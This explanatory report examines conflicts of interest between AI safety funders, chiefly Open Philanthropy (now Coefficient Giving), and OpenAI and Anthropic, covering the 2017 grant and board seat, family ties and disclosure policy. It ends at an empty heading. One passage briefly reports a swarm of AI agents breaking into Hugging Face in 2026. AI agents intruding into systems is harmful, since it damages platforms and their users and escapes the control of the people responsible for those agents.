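# Ties between AI safety funders and frontier AI companies

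## Who the funders and companies are, and what a conflict of interest is

AI safety is the work of finding and reducing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It includes research on keeping AI systems under human control, tests of what they can do, and proposals for regulating the companies that build them. A small number of wealthy donors pay for much of the work done outside those companies. Several of these donors, and several people who have run their foundations, have had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both frontier AI companies (companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models). The ties include board seats, shares, jobs and a marriage. They matter because the groups that depend on the donors' grants test these companies' models, judge their safety claims and argue about which laws should apply to them.

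### The funders

The largest safety funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures still supplies most of the money but has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Coefficient Giving's employees find and recommend grants, which the couple can decline. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions good opportunities that Good Ventures chose not to pursue, and suggests that some conservative AI policy groups may be a poor fit for Good Ventures. AI is one of about a dozen causes Coefficient Giving funds, alongside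 global health and farm animal welfare.

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Since 2019 he has given mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks part-time recommenders to assess applicants and advises its funders on grants. A forum tally, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, put 86% of that year's roughly $34 million under AI. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, and he is also an early investor in Anthropic. In 2026 Moskovitz joined him as the fund's second donor.

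The FTX Future Fund lasted less than a year. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched it with colleagues in February 2022 and promised more than $100 million within months, much of it for work on AI and pandemics. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Charities lost grants the fund had promised them, and some had to return money they had already received. FTX had also bought a stake in Anthropic.

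### The companies

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it a grant that came with a board seat, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money. After a restructuring in 2025, the nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a large stake in the company and makes grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a grantmaking platform, estimates the foundation's AI safety giving in 2026 at about $250 million, though by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of those grants. If the estimate is right, the foundation, whose wealth is largely OpenAI shares, will be the second-largest AI safety funder of 2026.

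A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They included the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, now two of its top executives. Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. It also reports that Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses in the same article that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, which is itself a party to this subject.

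### Why so few donors pay for so much

Most of these people came to AI through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find how to do the most good. In practice this often means choosing a cause before a charity. Coefficient Giving (2025) compares causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much additional money could achieve). Ten years ago, AI risk scored well on importance and neglectedness for anyone who took the arguments seriously, but very few wealthy people did. Alexander Berger, the organisation's chief executive, recalled the reasoning to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome."

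There was also an economic argument for funding safety work. A company that makes its AI more capable collects the reward quickly, while the risks are uncertain, come later and fall mostly on other people. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to spend too little on safety, and governments were slow to make up the shortfall. Open Philanthropy began making AI grants in 2015. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the early funding as highly speculative, with talent and strategic clarity both in short supply. The field stayed small for years, and the people who worried about AI risk knew one another. Some became grantmakers and some founded AI companies, so a number of the later ties began as friendships and working relationships.

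Coefficient Giving still dominates AI safety funding. It gave $409 million in 2025, according to Manifund's bulletin, or about 72% of the roughly $566 million from all the funders in the bulletin's table. The bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving out of about $1.85 billion, or 54%. The share is falling because other funders are growing faster, above all the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

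These percentages are rough because the underlying figures are often best guesses, some money is counted twice because one funder gave it to another, and Coefficient Giving's 2025 total includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. The table also leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety. But Coefficient Giving's share of grants understates its reach. Its staff advise more than 20 other donors to AI safety, and Moskovitz separately gave $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

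### What counts as a conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies have long paid doctors and researchers. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. In 2009, a US Institute of Medicine committee built on his work in *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the second chapter of its National Academies report. The committee's definition requires only that the circumstances create a risk of undue influence, not that they tend to produce it.

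A primary interest is whatever the professional role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a study. Secondary interests include money, career advancement, recognition, and favours to family, friends, students or colleagues. Most are legitimate, and they become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. The committee thought rules should concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and to regulate fairly, but denied that money is necessarily more corrupting than other secondary interests. A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances in which a secondary interest could improperly influence a professional decision, whether or not it actually does.

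That last point is a reply to the most common defence, some version of "look at my actual decisions". Outsiders usually cannot work out a person's motives, and seriously trying to would be slow and intrusive. They often cannot judge the decision either, or can do so only after the damage is done. The committee therefore asked about the person's situation rather than their character, so saying that a funder has a conflict of interest does not accuse them of dishonesty.

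Four neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with this one.

- **Bias** is a distortion in the judgement itself. A conflict of interest can cause it, but so can temperament, training or a bad theory, and a person with a conflict may show no bias at all.
- **Corruption** begins where the secondary interest has actually bent the decision. The committee treated that as a different kind of offence, such as misconduct or a kickback, which calls for different procedures.
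- **Mere appearance** is a category the committee wanted to abolish. Every conflict is a matter of how things look to people who cannot see motives. A separate class of "perceived" conflicts suggests that the "actual" ones are those where someone has already gone wrong, and it also lets poorly informed suspicion count as a charge.
- **Shared belief** is agreement about how the world works. Two people who both think that AI could be catastrophic, and that careful companies should lead, may make the same mistake together, but neither gains anything by it.

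Shared belief causes the most trouble in AI safety. Transformer points out that many of the organisations that monitor companies like Anthropic employ people who see the world much as Anthropic's staff do. That may well be a weakness of the field. Disclosure and recusal (stepping out of a decision because of a conflict) would do little about it, since whoever takes over the decision would hold the same belief. If there is a remedy, it is to fund people who disagree.

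The medical definition fits philanthropy imperfectly. A doctor has a duty to a patient, and a foundation's employees have a similar duty to its charitable purpose. But a rich individual who gives away his own money owes nobody a professional judgement about where it should go, and if he prefers causes that suit his investments, it is not obvious whom he has wronged. The definition starts to apply when he presents his giving as a judgement about what reduces risk, takes a tax deduction for it, or pays for work that the public will rely on as independent. Grantees have the clearest primary interest. An organisation that evaluates AI models, for example, exists to report accurately on them.

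Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee would ask how valuable the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship is, how much discretion the person has, how much harm could follow, and who would hold the person to account. Several of these factors make a safety funder's conflict more serious. Early shares in an AI company can be worth a great deal of money, the funders themselves consider the possible harm as great as any, and a private foundation answers to very few people. Discretion varies more between funders. A donor whose fund works through a dozen outside recommenders has less room to favour a company than one who picks each grant himself.

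### When belief and shares point the same way

Suppose a donor thinks that Anthropic makes the world safer and also owns its shares. Her beliefs and her finances both give her reason to help the company, so it is fair to ask whether there is any conflict. She might say that she would make the same grants without the shares, and that the investment is a sign of her sincerity, since she bought them because she already believed in the company.

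The definition still applies to her. Her primary interest is safety, and she wants the company to succeed only because she currently believes that will advance it. She could be wrong, since Anthropic might weaken a safeguard, lobby against a good law, or turn out to have sped up a dangerous race. She would then have to admit a mistake, as a donor without shares would, but also act against her own wealth. The risk is that she will want more evidence before she does, perhaps without noticing. The committee cites social science research suggesting that even small gifts can produce this sort of influence, and that it can affect people without their awareness.

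Influence is also harder to detect when a grantmaker's beliefs and financial interests favor the same grants. She would make those grants for either reason, so outsiders can't tell from her record whether her shares affect her decisions. If her beliefs and interests favored different grants, outsiders could see which she chose.

Her plan to give the profits away is a better defence than her sincerity. But a donor who plans to spend her gains on charity rather than on herself still wants those gains, and may want them more the more good she expects them to do. The committee would recognise part of this as a conflict of obligation, in which two duties each have a claim to come first. But her charitable plans for the money are no more relevant to judging whether Anthropic is safe than plans to spend it on herself would be.

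This doesn't mean she must sell. The committee accepted some conflicts when the benefits outweighed the risks and safeguards were in place. It gave the example of a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery and helps design an early trial of it. The conflict could be acceptable because the trial may need that scientist's expertise. An investor who can press a company on safety from the inside might make a similar argument, but would have to show that they actually do so.

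Since October 2026, Coefficient Giving's standard practice has been to give any equity from its impact investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets. Coefficient Giving keeps no financial interest in those companies. Manifund reports that this is meant to keep its AI policy funding independent of any stake in companies the policy would affect. The rule removes the shares but doesn't change anyone's beliefs, and a conflict-of-interest rule can do little more than that. It covers equity from those investments, but not what donors or employees own privately.

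### The kinds of tie, and two questions to ask of each

| Kind of tie | Example | Secondary interest |
|---|---|---|
| Grant with a board seat | Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI | Influence at the company, and a wish to see the grant succeed |
| Family or friendship | Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and his wife, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic | A relative's career and wealth |
| Share ownership | Jaan Tallinn's 2021 investment in Anthropic | Investment gains |
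| Investment with stolen money | FTX's 2022 purchase of a stake in Anthropic with customers' money | Investment gains, and a good name |
| Seat on an oversight body | Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 | Loyalty to former colleagues or funders |
| Staff move | Jacob Trefethen's move from Coefficient Giving to the OpenAI Foundation, which Smith reports | Present or hoped-for employment |
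| Charitable wealth from the company | The Anthropic co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth | Future donations |

Each tie in the table might affect how the funder treats the company or what the funder's grantees say. People often treat these as one question, but they need different evidence.

A funder's conduct and its grantees' conduct are separate questions, as a recent case shows. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Whether Coefficient Giving goes easy on an AI company depends on which critics it funds, which policies it backs and what its staff say in public. But even if Coefficient Giving were scrupulously fair and had never asked for anything,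 Redwood could still soften a finding because it guessed that its funder would dislike it.

Conversely, a funder might favour a company while its grantees criticise that company freely, because they have other donors to turn to. This is why Coefficient Giving's share of the field matters so much for the second question. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens the situation to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want to get less than half of their money from any one source. This is some evidence that they see dependence on one funder as a danger, though having varied donors also helps groups that work on policy to be heard.

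Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development, has said that Coefficient Giving does not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal is consistent with her explanation, but it is equally consistent with a sincere view that a pause is the wrong goal or that her group is the wrong one to pursue it. A funder with no tie to Anthropic might also have refused. A better test would be to look at what Coefficient Giving funded when its stated beliefs about safety conflicted with Anthropic's interests.

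## The 2017 grant that gave Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

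### The terms

Open Philanthropy set out the grant's terms in its announcement, *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). It would pay $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky and one other director would jointly oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy took no equity, so it would not profit if OpenAI did well. Good Ventures posted its own short notice with the same terms and reasoning.

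OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy instead proposed a grant for "general support", which the recipient can spend on anything. None of the $30 million had to go to safety. OpenAI could spend it on computers and on researchers who made its systems more capable, and most of its work at the time was of that kind. Any effect the grant had on safety would mostly have to come through Karnofsky.

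Before deciding, Open Philanthropy's staff visited OpenAI, talked to its leaders, and consulted other AI labs, safety organisations and their own technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers. Open Philanthropy disclosed this on the grant page, along with closer personal ties. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication.

### The case for paying for influence

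Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI would probably do some good with the money, but the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, might arrive within 20 years. If it does, the organisations building it will probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that only study the risks.
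2. Very few groups outside universities and government were explicitly trying to build it, were advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted best. A start-up called Vicarious might have fitted too, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy to tell.
3. Safety research is easier to do well inside such a group. It also looks more respectable to other AI researchers when a leading laboratory does it, so more of them might make a career of it.
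4. Nobody can plan ten years ahead in this field. A funder that works closely with a leading laboratory can react to whatever happens, which is worth more than backing any one line of research now.
5. OpenAI's leaders seemed to share Open Philanthropy's values while starting from different assumptions, and both organisations were in San Francisco, so the two sides could have useful arguments.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to push for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend), serious analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. He also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups that worried about AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

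Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing too much of any organisation's budget, because the grantee can become dependent on the funder and answerable mainly to it. The funder must then either give guidance that nobody else balances or leave the grantee with almost no accountability. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the size of this grant because OpenAI had other large donors, so the worry didn't apply. But by the same reasoning, the money alone would give Open Philanthropy little influence over OpenAI, and a board seat was a way to get some.

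The first step of the argument has held up very well. OpenAI became one of the most important organisations in AI, which hardly anyone outside the field would have predicted in 2017. The fifth step was always weaker. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early enthusiasm for distributing AI as widely as possible, and was reassured by a later public statement that OpenAI expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons. OpenAI's leaders had discussed this much earlier. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails released through litigation and by the company, includes a January 2016 message in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the technology got closer, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped recruitment. Sutskever's view was close to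 Open Philanthropy's, but the email also shows that OpenAI's public message already differed from its private thinking, which a funder relying on shared values couldn't have seen from outside.

The page never discusses whether $30 million of unrestricted money might speed up the development of dangerous AI, a concern that later became the main objection to the grant.

### What Karnofsky did on the board

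Boards meet in private, and there is little public record of Karnofsky's roughly four years as a director. Some of it comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor. Musk accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, of stealing a charity by building a business on top of it. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Altman testified in May 2026, and KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI. The grant was a side issue in the case, but the documents mention Karnofsky and Dustin Moskovitz, who provided the money for it.

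By September 2017, six months after the award, OpenAI's founders had been negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise far more money than a charity. That month Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison to OpenAI, sent him a summary of a conversation with Altman. She wrote that, according to Altman, Karnofsky "was irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but hadn't firmly committed. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million.

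This account is third-hand, since Zilis was reporting what Altman said about Karnofsky, and Altman may have had reasons to exaggerate the offer. If the account is accurate, Karnofsky heard about a major change early, objected to it, and tried to use the prospect of more money to stop it, which is what the grant was for. The for-profit plan collapsed that same week, but according to the emails, this was because Musk wanted more control than the other founders would give him.

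The plan came back in another form in March 2019, when OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A draft of the announcement in the email archive lists Karnofsky among the directors. Under the rules in the draft, the nonprofit's board would control the company, only a minority of directors could own a stake in it, and directors with a stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A director responsible for governance would presumably want rules like these. Such a director would presumably also want the OpenAI Charter of April 2018, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. Nobody in the emails credits Karnofsky with the rules or the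 Charter, and the other directors had their own reasons to want them.

He also had only one vote, on a board that was growing. An email from March 2018 describes Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, as a potential fifth director to replace Musk. The draft from a year later lists eight directors, including Reid Hoffman, who was also an investor in the new company. Funding was becoming a weaker source of influence too. A possible $100 million meant a lot to OpenAI in 2017, but Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

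Moskovitz gave the fullest account from Open Philanthropy's side, in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that he wasn't sure what he could legally share, and that it is generally hard to show what any one director changed. Another forum user recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to good changes she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. The seat may well have led to such changes, but the evidence is weak, since one account is a donor describing his own grant and the other is a forum user's memory of a conversation. Neither names a decision that went differently because Karnofsky was there.

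The secrecy comes partly from having influence through a board seat. A director learns more than an outside critic and gets a vote, but he is expected to act for the organisation and usually has to keep confidential the details that a critic could publish. Karnofsky also had to help judge whether his own grant had worked.

### The end of the seat, and the missing review

Anthropic's founders, including Karnofsky's wife, left OpenAI around the end of 2020. This gave him a conflict of interest between OpenAI and its new rival, and he left OpenAI's board in 2021. Outsiders seem to have noticed mainly because the website changed. In the forum thread *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI?*, users saw that the list of directors now included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, and no longer included Karnofsky. One user called his departure "pretty wild" because so much of the case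 for the grant had rested on his being on the board, though another comment pointed out that the grant was only for three years. Toner stayed until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him.

Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 how it would judge the partnership. It planned an informal review every year and a deeper one at the end of the three years, when it would consider renewal. It set itself three questions:

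- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
- How closely did Open Philanthropy agree with OpenAI's leaders on the key issues?

When deciding whether to renew the grant, Open Philanthropy would ask whether OpenAI looked like a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

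The grant page still carried no review in July 2025, more than five years after the term ended. Open Philanthropy had promised only to do a review, not to publish it, and may have done one internally. Some of the answers are fairly obvious anyway. OpenAI remained a leading group. Agreement with its leaders looks much worse in hindsight, since many of the people whose views on risk were closest to Open Philanthropy's left to start a competitor. Outsiders still can't answer the first question, which matters most to anyone who might copy the approach.

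### Hoffman's objection: OpenAI was selling something else

Hoffman published his criticism within weeks of the grant. Some people thought Open Philanthropy had got a bargain, since $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had announced at its launch. Hoffman argued that if the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else for the seat, most obviously an endorsement. Open Philanthropy was becoming effective altruists' default source of guidance on giving, so people who cared about AI risk would take its support as a sign that OpenAI was a safety project, and each organisation would gain credibility from the other.

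Readers of his blog disagreed in the comments. One, who said she was friends with someone who connected the two organisations, asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, since it had famous founders and could hire whom it liked. She suggested OpenAI might simply have valued Karnofsky's advice and charged for the seat so that it could refuse others more easily. Another reader made a point that turned out to be better, writing that a $1 billion pledge didn't mean OpenAI had $1 billion in the bank, and that $30 million might be a large share of what it really had.

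Musk told his co-founders in 2015, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide", but he testified at the trial that he gave $38 million, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) gives OpenAI's own totals of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The table compares the grant with these and other figures, assuming that Open Philanthropy paid all three instalments.

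| Yardstick | Amount | The grant by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Funding announced at OpenAI's launch | $1 billion | 3% |
| All donations to the nonprofit | about $135 million | 22% |
| Donations from everyone except Musk | about $90 million | 33% |
| Musk's donations, by his own testimony | $38 million | 79% as large |
| OpenAI's spending in 2017 | about $30 million | one year's instalment is a third |
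| OpenAI's fundraising in 2018 | just under $50 million | one year's instalment is a fifth |

So Hoffman was wrong about the price, but he had already addressed that possibility. He argued that if the money didn't matter to OpenAI, it was getting an endorsement, and if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was substantially enlarging an organisation that he thought made AI more dangerous. The later figures put the grant in the second case, though OpenAI could have wanted the endorsement as well.

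In his reply to a sceptical reader, he also worried that someone a year later would see OpenAI on a list of AI safety grants, hear no criticism of it from the other groups on the list, and take their silence for consensus. He wasn't worried about people who already followed the subject.

### Later critics, and Karnofsky's reply

The complaints grew louder after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and other companies rushed to catch up. Critics in online forums said that the money and the endorsement had helped a dangerous company move faster. They also said that the seat had achieved little, since the board failed to keep Altman out in 2023, and that nobody had been held accountable. One critic wanted everyone involved in the grant excluded from future AI safety decisions.

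Karnofsky had already defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He conceded that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare and is bad if nothing else changes. But he thought OpenAI had also set some good precedents, and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been a negative force. He also considered the grant a separate matter from OpenAI's overall effect on the world, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions.

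Karnofsky's argument is good if a careless start-up with the same talent would have taken OpenAI's place. It is much weaker if DeepMind would instead have led for several more years without a serious competitor, because DeepMind also had safety researchers and would have been under less pressure to hurry. Musk's emails from 2016 and 2018 suggest that catching up with DeepMind was a large part of why OpenAI existed.

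Some defenders of the grant tried to estimate its effects. One suggested that it might have made the AI race 0.001% faster overall and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, which would be an excellent trade-off. A critic replied that even a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than a 5% gain in focus would do good, but admitted that a decent counterargument could change his mind. Nobody had measured either effect. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured on alignment over four years, and another defender said the grant had proved worthwhile, but OpenAI disbanded the team behind the promise the next year.

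The criticism about the board depends on what one could have expected in 2017. The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman and used it. A defender noted that prediction markets had for a while shown a real chance that he would stay out, so it wasn't obvious in advance that the board's control was worthless. Another critic thought the seat had been a good buy and that the mistake was giving it up so easily.

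Several people objected that punishing grantmakers whenever a grant turns out badly would lead them to make only cautious ones. That seems right but incomplete. One of them proposed a better test, which is whether the decision-makers took opposing views seriously at the time or used their standing to dismiss them. A published review would have let outsiders apply that test. Without one, the critics have a fair complaint, even if the grant itself was a reasonable risk.

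### Would OpenAI have lacked the money or the people?

Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". That must be right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old and had dozens of employees. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019, or other donors would have given more. As he remembered it, Altman was not desperate to close a deal and had simply invited Open Philanthropy to join in. He hoped the grant had slowed OpenAI down, and strongly doubted that it had sped it up.

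Brockman's private notes from November 2017, which OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces, provide some support for this. He wrote that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". According to OpenAI, Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations when Musk withheld funding late that year. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth.

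Other evidence, however, suggests that OpenAI needed money. *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the suspension left OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash". OpenAI aimed to raise $100 million in 2018 and got about half. The report lists Good Ventures among the major donors, along with Hoffman's foundation and Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Altman and OpenAI both had something to gain at trial from stressing how badly the nonprofit needed money, because that helped to justify the for-profit. This is a reason to discount their account slightly, although the missed fundraising target is a fact.

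Moskovitz also suggested that OpenAI could have drawn on the $1 billion its founders had pledged. The notes from 2017 make that hard to believe. Musk complained to Brockman that he hadn't expected to provide 70% of the cash, and that there were "all these names on the website" who had given nothing. He also complained about Moskovitz, writing that "dustin donated but doesn't even show up personally". Musk had stopped giving and most of the other pledges were unpaid, so $10 million a year from a donor who kept paying mattered more to OpenAI than it had seemed to in March.

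To show why this could matter, a forum user who argued with Moskovitz compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough that attracts large investors. With the roughly $105 million that OpenAI got from its other donors, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.99^105, or about 65%. With the full $135 million, it is about 74%. Moskovitz called it a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious and watched it raise round after round on a good story and small milestones, with no single breakthrough. The 1% is invented, and if investors do fund small milestones, as he says, less money would have led to a smaller or earlier investment round, not a failure to raise one.

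Together, these points suggest that the grant probably sped OpenAI up somewhat, most of all in 2018, and that OpenAI would have survived without it. Turning to investors earlier might also have been worse for safety, because OpenAI would have had to promise them returns sooner and from a weaker position. The grant could easily have both delayed the for-profit company, as Moskovitz thinks, and kept a dangerous laboratory growing until investors arrived, as the critics think.

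The effect on staff is harder to measure and may well be larger. One defender of the grant guessed that people motivated by effective altruism had sped up AI progress by between six months and three years by working at OpenAI, and that the money was trivial compared with their labour. He didn't think the grant was the reason most of them were there. The dates support this in the best-known cases, because Amodei and Christiano were already OpenAI researchers, and had been advising Open Philanthropy, when it made the grant. OpenAI would have had a safety team anyway. The grant most likely influenced later recruits, for whom Karnofsky's presence on the board was a reason to think that OpenAI was a responsible place to work. Nobody has counted how many people that persuaded, or how many of them ended up working on safety.

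## Marriage, shared homes and the disclosure of personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed personal ties in two sentences near the end of its 2017 announcement of the OpenAI grant, under the heading "Relationship disclosures". Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

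Some of these ties were older than Open Philanthropy. When Karnofsky left the organisation in 2024, Dustin Moskovitz commented on Karnofsky's *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) and thanked Daniela Amodei for "luring him to San Francisco for that first meeting" with Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The meeting had taken place about fourteen years earlier, so Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had a small part in creating the largest AI safety funder.

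Open Philanthropy treated the friendships partly as an advantage, expecting the "informal relationships" between the two staffs to help them communicate. It was probably right, since people who trust each other can argue more frankly, but they also find it harder to turn each other down.

### How each tie could have affected the grant

The engagement gave Karnofsky a family interest in OpenAI, because his future brother-in-law worked there and the $30 million grant would help fund its research and make his job more secure. Nobody in the house could become wealthy from the grant, though, because OpenAI was still a nonprofit and had no shares to distribute.

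The family's interest in OpenAI grew later, when Daniela Amodei went to work there, both siblings became vice presidents, and she came to hold equity in the company. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum have objected to the promotions, but no public evidence links the promotions to the grant. One critic, who argued more carefully, was confident that Karnofsky sincerely thought the grant would do good, but thought that people can most easily deceive themselves about a decision whose merits are this unclear.

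The shared house could have affected the decision even without any family interest. Karnofsky could hear about OpenAI at home from people he trusted, while a laboratory whose researchers lived elsewhere would have had to make its case in meetings. Refusing the grant would have been awkward because he lived with two of OpenAI's employees. The awkwardness would also have continued after the award, because a director overseeing safety work may have to tell the people doing it that it isn't good enough.

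### Advice from the grantee's own researchers

Open Philanthropy judged OpenAI and DeepMind the best fit for a partnership "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and at least two of those advisors worked at OpenAI.

Relying on OpenAI's researchers for advice would have been a problem even if Karnofsky had never met them. Employees have their salaries and colleagues to think about, and even those who ignore both have usually joined the laboratory they think is best. A funder that asks OpenAI's researchers which laboratories lead the field is therefore likely to hear that OpenAI does. Removing Karnofsky from the decision would not have helped, since his replacement would have relied on the same advice. New advisers would have solved that problem, but Karnofsky would still have been engaged to Amodei's sister.

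In Open Philanthropy's defence, few people in 2017 understood both advanced AI and the arguments about its dangers, and some of the best of them worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also consulted people elsewhere. It could have treated Amodei and Christiano as representatives of the applicant, asking them to explain OpenAI's work and asking other people to judge its quality. It did not say whether it did this. It also did not name the person who investigated the grant, or say that Karnofsky or the two advisers had stepped back from any part of the decision.

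### Why Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationships

Five months after the award, in August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing disclosures of this kind. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that staff who investigate grants must instead tell the people who approve them about any relationship that might be relevant, and should lean towards openness when unsure. The approvers consider the relationship before they decide. Open Philanthropy didn't want to rule out grants to people its staff knew, because staff often had strong connections in their fields and it would have missed some of its best opportunities.

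It also removed most of the disclosures it had published, keeping a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to understanding the basic case for a grant. The OpenAI disclosure stayed up, and it plausibly meets both conditions.

Open Philanthropy said it made the change because its thinking about what information is important to share had evolved, and because some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. The privacy reason is a good one in many cases. For example, a junior grantmaker who is dating someone at a small charity has a fair claim to keep that out of a public database, as does their partner. The other reason is hard to assess because Open Philanthropy didn't explain why its thinking had changed. It said it might still disclose a relationship when this would help others learn from its work.

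Privacy is a weaker argument for not disclosing a tie when it involves the head of the organisation and its largest AI grant. He had more power over the decision than anyone junior to him, and fewer people were in a position to object. Under the 2017 policy, Open Philanthropy decides which ties the public needs to know about, including those of its own leaders.

The main objection to undisclosed recusals is that outsiders cannot check them. If a grantmaker declares that their partner works at an AI lab and a colleague takes over the grant, that is good practice, but outsiders cannot distinguish this from a case where the grantmaker declared nothing and approved the grant alone. The public has to trust the process, which is a lot to ask when the funder supplies most of a field's money.

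### The present rules

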